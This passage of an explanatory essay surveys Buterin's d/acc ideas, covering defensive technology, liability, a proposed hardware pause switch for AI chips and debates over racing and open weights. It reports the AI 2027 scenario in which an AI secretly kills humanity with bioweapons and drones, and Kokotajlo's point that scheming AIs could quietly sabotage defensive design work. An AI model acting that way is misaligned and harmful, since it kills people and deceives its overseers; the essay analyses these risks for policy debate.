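| Filtered air, 50% of people take precautions | 1.05 | 1,600 |
| Filtered air, 60% of people take precautions | 0.96 | 660 |

No single measure has to be very good, and nobody has to be forced to do anything. But the outbreak grows if only half of people take precautions, and even at a reproduction number of 0.96 it shrinks slowly. If each round of infection takes five days, new infections fall by only about 40% in two months, so the ending Buterin describes would require better filters, more cooperation or a quick vaccine.

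### Can people tell which technologies are defensive?

d/acc requires people to know in advance which technologies favor defense. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, liked the essay but expected this to be very difficult, because most technologies have more than one use. Many countries with nuclear weapons describe them as defensive. In his 2024 notes, Nielsen added the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed. A shield sounds purely defensive, but many analysts thought it would make the United States more likely to strike first, since it would have less to fear from retaliation. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who immunizes his own side before releasing a disease.

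Buterin replies that "freedom" also has unclear edges and is still a useful principle. That is fair if most of the important cases are clear, but Sandberg describes some that were not. In one, Soviet military censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar and let him publish it, and American engineers then used it to build stealth bombers. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when a technology acts directly on the problem and harder when it has many uses. By that test, the effects of air filters are easy to predict, while AI is close to the hardest case.

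Nielsen also asks who will pay. Safety is often a public good: people benefit whether or not they contributed, so companies earn too little from providing it. He points out that the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and that Buterin does not say how markets should change. In 2025 Buterin proposed "deep funding", in which jurors compare a small sample of projects and competing AI models extend their judgments to the rest. Deep funding might help a fund divide its money well, but somebody still has to provide the money, and Balvi's came from a windfall.

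Nielsen worries most about what he calls "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilization and would be trivial to make if people knew how. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist. If some do, he thinks d/acc would be a good start, but that the only way to govern the recipes would be to avoid discovering them. Neither he nor Buterin can show whether they exist. d/acc could still make some of them less deadly, since good air filtering would help even against a virus that anyone could make at home.

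### Software, cryptography and human minds

Buterin is most confident about software. He told 80,000 Hours that if attackers and defenders both had an AI that finds every bug, developers would run it before releasing their code, and attackers would have nothing left to find. AI could also help with formal verification, in which a programmer states mathematically what the code must do and a computer checks a proof that it always does. In 2026, after an experimenter used AI to prototype Ethereum's plans up to 2030 within weeks, Buterin said the method came with massive caveats. He urged developers to put the time they saved into testing, formal verification and building several independent versions, according to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin says AI vibe coding prototyped the 2030 Ethereum plan*.

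The argument is good for new software whose developers have tools as strong as the attackers' and use them first, but weaker for old systems that nobody updates. A proof that a program meets its specification also doesn't help if the specification is wrong, and it doesn't guarantee that the underlying cryptography is secure. Most encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody has found a fast way to solve, so a program that implements it correctly can still become insecure when someone discovers a new attack.

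Sandberg writes that fully developed quantum computers could break nearly all current encryption, and that the US National Security Agency, Google and others are racing to introduce replacements first. He considers this a model case of differential technology development, because experts know about the threat and can build the defense before it arrives. But the replacements cannot protect messages that an attacker has already copied and stored. Many zero-knowledge proofs and cryptocurrency signatures also rely on mathematics that quantum computers could break, so some of Buterin's defensive tools need replacing too.

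Wiblin suggested in the 80,000 Hours interview that AI might favor defense when machines attack machines, because defenders can patch a flaw almost as soon as they find it. But nobody can patch human biology or psychology this way, so it might be easier for AI to infect or manipulate people than to protect them. Buterin answered that people need machines that guard them as they deal with the world, much as some cryptocurrency wallets already warn users about scams.

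He added that an attacker's advantage in one domain does not have to lead to disaster, because stronger domains can compensate. A reader of the interview asked how cyber defense could make up for weak defenses against engineered diseases. Secure computers can stop an attacker who has to hack a laboratory before making a virus. But an attacker who can choose between separate methods will use the one with the weakest defenses.

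### Would defenses hold against a superintelligence?

In July 2025, Buterin applied these ideas to an extreme case in his reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario from that April about the arrival of superhuman AI. In one of its endings, an AI called Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030, activates the weapons with a chemical spray and kills the survivors with drones. Kokotajlo (2025), who wrote the scenario with the blogger Scott Alexander and others, reposted Buterin's reply with his own objections in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

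Buterin accepts the scenario's fast progress for the sake of argument, but says the scenario assumes that almost all the benefits go to the attacker. He argues that if AI has cured cancer and aging by 2029, everyone else's defenses should also be much better than the scenario assumes. He estimates that better air quality could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defenses by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18. He gives a range of 10 to 20, which he says would be enough to stop even measles.

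These are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the measures do not overlap. Without immunity, one person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. Dividing by 18 leaves at most one new infection per case, but dividing by 10 leaves 1.2 to 1.8, so the disease keeps spreading. The claim about measles therefore holds only in the upper part of his range. Buterin admits that the measures would not stop mosquito-sized killer drones. He argues that defenses could deter an AI from attacking without guaranteeing victory, as long as the attack had a high chance of partly failing.

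Buterin's defenses would work only if Consensus-1 did not control all the local authorities responsible for physical security, could not hack everyone's defenses at once, and did not persuade people that they have no need to defend themselves. To counter persuasion, he wants people to have their own AI that is loyal to them and only slightly less capable than the AI trying to persuade them. Since not everyone would have one in time, he would start with politicians, officials and programmers who make important decisions.

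Kokotajlo agreed that a real conflict would probably be messier than he had described. But he thought the preconditions would fail, because the leading companies would merge or crush their rivals and nobody else would have a trustworthy AI close to the frontier. The only AIs able to design good defenses would then be the ones planning the attack, and they could quietly do the work badly. Another commenter, Tom Davidson, suggested that staff could ask human experts for the best defensive projects and become suspicious if the AI missed them. Kokotajlo doubted that enough people would agree on what the omissions meant. Davidson's stronger argument was that a rival six months behind could still catch up if an AI needs years to build the factories and robots for a takeover.

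Kokotajlo also disputed Buterin's preference for protecting potential victims over hunting down attackers. He wrote that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because giving everyone body armor would not be feasible. He thought the best strategy for superintelligence was to make sure the most powerful AIs were trustworthy.

The two men disagree more about whether anyone will be able to compete with the leading AI than about defenses such as air filters. Buterin's reply holds only if the second-best AI stays close behind and works for people, but in 2023 he doubted that such a balance could last. Some of his defenses do not depend on that balance. People can filter air and secure critical software before a superintelligence exists, and both would help against ordinary diseases and criminals. The more advanced defenses, such as a wearable device that makes and injects treatments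 for any new infection, would probably need a superintelligent designer, and people would have to trust that designer.

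## How both camps received the essay, and whether building defenses is enough

Buterin's essay pleased people who rarely agreed about AI. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin told him it might be the only thing that both Andreessen and AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, a social media account that warns of extinction, had ever shared approvingly. That was Wiblin's impression, and people can share an essay without agreeing with all of it. Buterin had also consulted both sides before he published. *My techno-optimism* thanks, among others, Nate Soares, who leads a research institute that expects superintelligence to kill everyone, and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm.

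Buterin attributes the essay's reception to his taking two fears seriously. Some readers mainly feared that AI would kill everyone, and others that a totalitarian world government would use AI to make itself permanent. He also thought people needed a future to work toward. He told Wiblin that someone who only asks for a delay has to explain what the extra time is for.

Buterin also explains to each group how d/acc fits what it already believes. To supporters of e/acc, he presents it as a more selective kind of acceleration. To effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, he presents it as differential technology development with more weight on democracy. To libertarians, he presents it as a version of their philosophy with less trust in the techno-capital machine and more acceptance of some government intervention now to prevent a much greater loss of freedom later. Each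 group has to give something up, and e/acc supporters give up the most because they want everything to go faster.

Wiblin suggested, more cynically, that everyone liked the essay because Buterin had not chosen a side. Buterin replied that policy has more than one dimension, and that he could do more by influencing what people build than by pushing only for faster or slower development. That answer works for air filters, which both camps can support, but it doesn't help a company decide whether to train a more powerful model next month. In an online discussion, one reader made the same complaint, that d/acc could not unite people who thought some technologies had to slow down. Another doubted that AI would allow decentralization at all, arguing that copies of one AI could cooperate so easily that huge organizations would outcompete small ones.

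Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc who posts as Beff Jezos, debated Buterin in March 2026 on a podcast from the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm. The hosts' summary in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) describes e/acc as going faster because "progress is the only path forward", and d/acc as accelerating carefully to avoid losing control. The two men discussed whether anyone can steer acceleration, which was also Buterin's first disagreement with Andreessen. The firm reposted the debate in April as a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Andreessen's side was evidently willing to hear the case for d/acc, though the summaries don't suggest either man changed his mind.

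### Companies and conferences

Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator, also acted on the essay by launching def/acc, a program for companies that build defensive technology. Its co-founder Matt Clifford had co-led the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in 2023. According to 80,000 Hours, the incubator paid participants' living expenses for 12 weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000 in each company, then spent another 12 weeks preparing the companies to raise money.

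The name def/acc keeps "defensive" but drops "decentralized" and "democratic". A startup can easily pursue defense without the other two, because investors often want it to own something competitors can't copy. Buterin complained in *d/acc* that the leading projects in most of his favored fields, including vaccines and brain-computer interfaces, were proprietary.

Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference, held a "d/acc Discovery Day" in late 2024, with speakers on biology, physical defense, cybersecurity, information and neurotechnology. Buterin was pleased that people from these fields took a real interest in one another's work, which he contrasted with sitting through operas at school because he was supposed to like them. The audience had come to an Ethereum conference, so it probably already shared his enthusiasm for decentralization. Neither the incubator nor the conference tested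 whether d/acc could protect anyone from a superintelligence.

### The objection from short timelines

Buterin wrote in January 2025 that the most compelling argument against his essay came from people who work on AI safety. They agreed that his defenses would be good to have if strong AI were half a century away. But they expected AI to match human abilities within about three years and to become superintelligent about three years later. They thought this would leave too little time to rebuild the world's defenses, so governments would also have to slow dangerous AI, even if doing so upset powerful people.

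Buterin had given Wiblin a partial answer in 2024. Because his forecasts varied so widely, he thought some people should work on projects that would take decades, which would also give others a reason to buy time. This supports doing both kinds of work, but it leaves open how to buy that time. In 2025 he admitted that his essay had offered only "vague appeals" not to build risky superintelligence, and asked what rules he would support if the danger were high and perhaps five years away.

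He began with two ways such rules could go wrong. One is that they become outdated. SB-1047, a California bill that failed in 2024, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin disagreed with the many critics who said it threatened open-source developers, because few of their models cost that much. But the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a very good model for about $6 million, and other developers began spending more on running their models and less on training them. Training cost was therefore becoming a poor guide to what a model could do.

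The other problem is that governments exempt their own armed forces from AI regulation. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely builders of a superintelligence that destroys humanity, because they take frightening risks and make mistakes. A law that restrained only private companies would not cover them.

### Making someone pay for the damage

Buterin's first proposal is liability, which means that people harmed by an AI could sue those responsible. A legislator would not have to predict which models will be dangerous, so the rule should age better than a limit on training costs. He considers four groups who might pay:

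- **Users** decide what the AI does. If they had to pay for its mistakes, they would want products that keep following their instructions, which he calls "mecha suits for the human mind", and would avoid AIs that act on their own.
- **Deployers** run an AI as a service for others. They usually have more money than individual users and can monitor how people use the system.
- **Developers** build the model. If a model is open, other people may alter it after its release, but Buterin expects the most powerful models to be closed anyway.
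- **Owners of hijacked equipment** would pay if an AI took over their computers or machines and used them to cause a catastrophe. Buterin likes this idea best as a form of d/acc, because it would push companies everywhere to secure their systems.

Buterin would hold users liable first, because making developers pay could encourage them to keep their models closed, collect identity documents and spy on customers. An individual user might be unable to pay damages, but a developer's average customer could, so developers would still compete to offer products that didn't expose customers to lawsuits.

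Liability works badly for the largest harms, because nobody can pay more than they own. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 trillion, but the company can expect to pay at most $1 billion, a thousandth as much. After an extinction, nobody would sue. Liability can still make companies fix the ordinary security flaws that a dangerous AI would exploit, but it would also punish some victims. A small hospital with old computers might owe damages for an attack it could not have afforded to prevent. Buterin warns against imposing liability everywhere, because fear of lawsuits keeps small innovators out, and he concedes that liability would not restrain militaries.

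### A switch for the world's AI chips

If liability were not enough, Buterin would support a hardware pause, meaning the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. He thinks a year of urgent, wartime-style work could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work.

He describes one way to build it, in which manufacturers would put a small security chip inside every industrial AI processor. Once a week, three major international bodies would each publish a digital signature, a code that only its owner can produce but anyone can check. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties. The chip would let the processor run for another week only if it received all three signatures. Because the signatures would be the same for every device, the bodies could not keep one country's processors running while stopping another's. If any one of them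 refused to sign, all the processors would stop within about a week.

Buterin gives several reasons for preferring this to other restrictions:

- Developers would lose little until somebody used the switch.
- Every generation of AI has depended on computing power, so a rule about hardware should survive changes in how people train models.
- Inspectors could check data centers at random, and a military could not get a quiet exemption as it could from a law.
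- Consumer devices would be exempt. He expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to them.

He also contrasts it with the plan of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wanted the United States to win the race to advanced AI and then force China to accept limits. Buterin thinks that if anyone has to accept limits, everyone should accept the same ones.

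An accelerationist could object that the plan gives each of the three bodies the power to shut down most of the world's AI, or to threaten a shutdown to get something else. Hospitals and power companies that depended on AI would lose it too. By Andreessen's reasoning, every month of the pause would cause deaths. Buterin's point about nuisance is also weak, because most phones and laptops already go online every day. His best defense is that none of the three bodies could use this power to gain AI for itself, which makes the scheme safer than the single controlling body he rejects, though the danger of blackmail remains.

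People who worry about extinction would have other complaints. The switch works only if somebody uses it in time, and a dangerous AI might show no warning signs or might hide them. New processors would also have to replace most existing ones before the switch could work. If superintelligence is six years away, negotiating a treaty, designing a new chip and replacing the old ones could take most of that time, so Buterin's proposal is open to the same objection he meant it to address.

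Cheating is also a serious problem. Suppose the scheme covers 95% of the world's AI computing power, and one military secretly keeps 4% on older chips. A pause would then cut usable computing power by 95%, as Buterin wants, but the military would control four-fifths of what was left. Random inspections would have to be able to find fairly small hidden stocks.

Buterin calls both liability and the pause flawed stopgaps. He expects that in about five years a laptop will be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today, and his scheme exempts laptops. The time gained would help only if people used it for something lasting, and he would use it for d/acc.

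### Buterin's changing view of the pace

Buterin told Wiblin in 2024 that he thought AI progress was slowing and that disaster within five years had become less likely. In January 2025 he wrote that superintelligence might take five years or 50. By 28 November 2026 he sounded much more impressed by AI, writing in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) that people had been dealing with chatbots in 2024 and that "in 2026, we are proving the Riemann Hypothesis", a mathematical problem that had been open since 1859.

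He still did not commit to a date, and thought anyone with more than medium confidence about the future was "totally crazy". He objected to the leading companies' race under both forecasts he considered. He thought that if AI will be about as important as the Industrial Revolution, a small group in one country should not decide who gets to benefit from it. He also could not understand why people who believe AI could destroy the world within three years were building it at full speed.

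### Stop alone, or race ahead?

The essay was a reply to Scott Alexander, the co-author of *AI 2027*, whom Buterin has admired as a hero since his teens. In *Against SURA*, Alexander had criticized the view that people should "Stop Unilaterally" and "Raise Awareness". He was writing about companies that take seriously the problem of alignment, or making an AI's goals match human values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition of SURA, under which such a company must stop even if its rivals continue, its employees should quit even if it is better than its competitors, and a country that shares these worries should restrict AI even if others keep racing.

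Alexander's first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a worldwide pause. He thinks it probably won't happen, so his fallback is Plan C. In Buterin's summary of Plan C, the safety-minded companies race to widen their lead, then pause together when AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent. They then put all their effort into making one AI safe, and release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up. Alexander argues that SURA would ruin this plan by removing the careful companies from the race, and that it would not make a worldwide pause more likely.

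The economics blogger Nicholas Decker agreed with him. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that monitoring an AI and delaying its training cost money, so only a company with a lead can afford them. If the leaders paused, he argues, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. A company recruiting software engineers sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

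Buterin's objection to Plan C draws on Alexander's own essay *Guided by the Beauty of our Weapons*, which argued that reasoned debate is an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for everyone. Buterin thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everybody did the same, and he calls Plan C the opposite. A company with bad values can race just as fast as one with good values, and both will say they need to win because the other is dangerous. He sees little practical difference between Plan C and cruder calls for America to dominate AI.

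A made-up example shows how the reasoning can mislead a company. Suppose a careless developer working alone has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. A second company joins the race and has a 60% chance of finishing first. It believes its own AI would carry only a 20% risk, but the competition makes the first developer hurry, which raises that developer's risk to 50%. The total risk is then 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 50% = 32%, so joining seems to make the world safer. But if the second company's true risk is also 40%, the total rises to 44%. Joining helps only if the second company's true risk is below about 33%, and every company that joins will think it meets this standard, though some will be wrong.

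The example supports Buterin's worry, but it also shows that Alexander could be right about a particular company. That depends on how much safer the company is than the others and how much it speeds them up, and Buterin's moral rule doesn't settle either question.

Alexander replied that he had always preferred a mutual pause or, failing that, one among the most careful companies. He denied that people who fail to get such an agreement should make the better side surrender. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his comparisons. He wants countries to avoid war, but would not ask Ukrainians to desert while Russia attacks them. He would like all countries to give up nuclear weapons, but does not want one to disarm while its enemies keep theirs.

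Pace thinks these comparisons leave out the danger that the better side creates. He offers one of his own: drug cartels are arming to overthrow Mexico's government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to restore democracy later. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward these citizens or arrest them too. His complaint is fair, because a Ukrainian victory would not risk killing everyone. But the government in his example can arrest both groups, whereas Alexander is asking what to do in the harder case where nobody can stop the other side.

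Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, accepts that much of the hope for survival may lie in preparing for Plan A to fail, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that a few more resignations would ruin Plan C, and expects reasonable versions of SURA to help that plan. He thinks people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a leading company announce it has halted work on more capable AI, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume the work if others do not follow. The company would lose some of its lead but find out whether its rivals were waiting for someone to go first. It could instead promise to pause once its rivals did, but Irving thinks that might be no easier to arrange, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether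 they had paused. His proposal answers much of Alexander's case, provided the company's lead is long enough to last through the pause.

According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin suggests in his essay that a worried employee could quit and explain why, leave quietly, or move to work that only benefits society. He also suggests a "transparent sandbox", which would divide a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) among several jurisdictions. As with the three signatures, no party could run the system alone.

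### Should everyone have the weights?

Buterin is also sympathetic to companies in China and elsewhere that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Critics call some of these companies "distillation attackers", but Buterin writes that he has a hard time taking the insult seriously. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* points out that developers use it for many ordinary purposes, such as building small tools that process documents.

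His reasons are partly political. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he worries a winning company would share its gains mainly with citizens of its own country, leaving people elsewhere with no enforceable claim to them. Open models would give those people technology that a foreign company could not take away and that they could use to build their own defenses. But they still would not have an equal say, because only a few organizations can afford to train the best models.

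In July 2026, 235 technology companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, made a related argument about safety in a letter defending open weights. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* quotes their claim that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", because attackers can breach them and outsiders may not notice when they go wrong. The signers have commercial reasons to say so, since Nvidia, for example, sells chips to anyone who runs a model, but a breach of a widely used system would affect all its customers at once.

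The obvious objection is that attackers can use open weights too. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Mowshowitz argues that defenders need a better model than attackers have, because equal access lets attackers do a lot of damage before anyone finishes patching. He adds that attackers used to be short of skilled people, because most did not want to join them, and that AI removes this limit.

For example, suppose attackers need five days with a new model to find and exploit a flaw, and defenders need 30 days to repair every affected system. If both get the model on the same day, the last systems to be repaired are exposed for 25 days. Giving defenders the model 25 days earlier would remove that gap. A company could therefore give defenders early access and release the weights later, which would answer much of Mowshowitz's objection where repairs are quick. But someone would have to decide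 who counts as a defender, and a country left off the list would have reason to want an open model of its own.

Open weights also make Buterin's own hardware pause harder to carry out. The pause would stop most large-scale training, but nobody could take back a model that people had already downloaded, and his exemption for consumer devices would let them keep running it.
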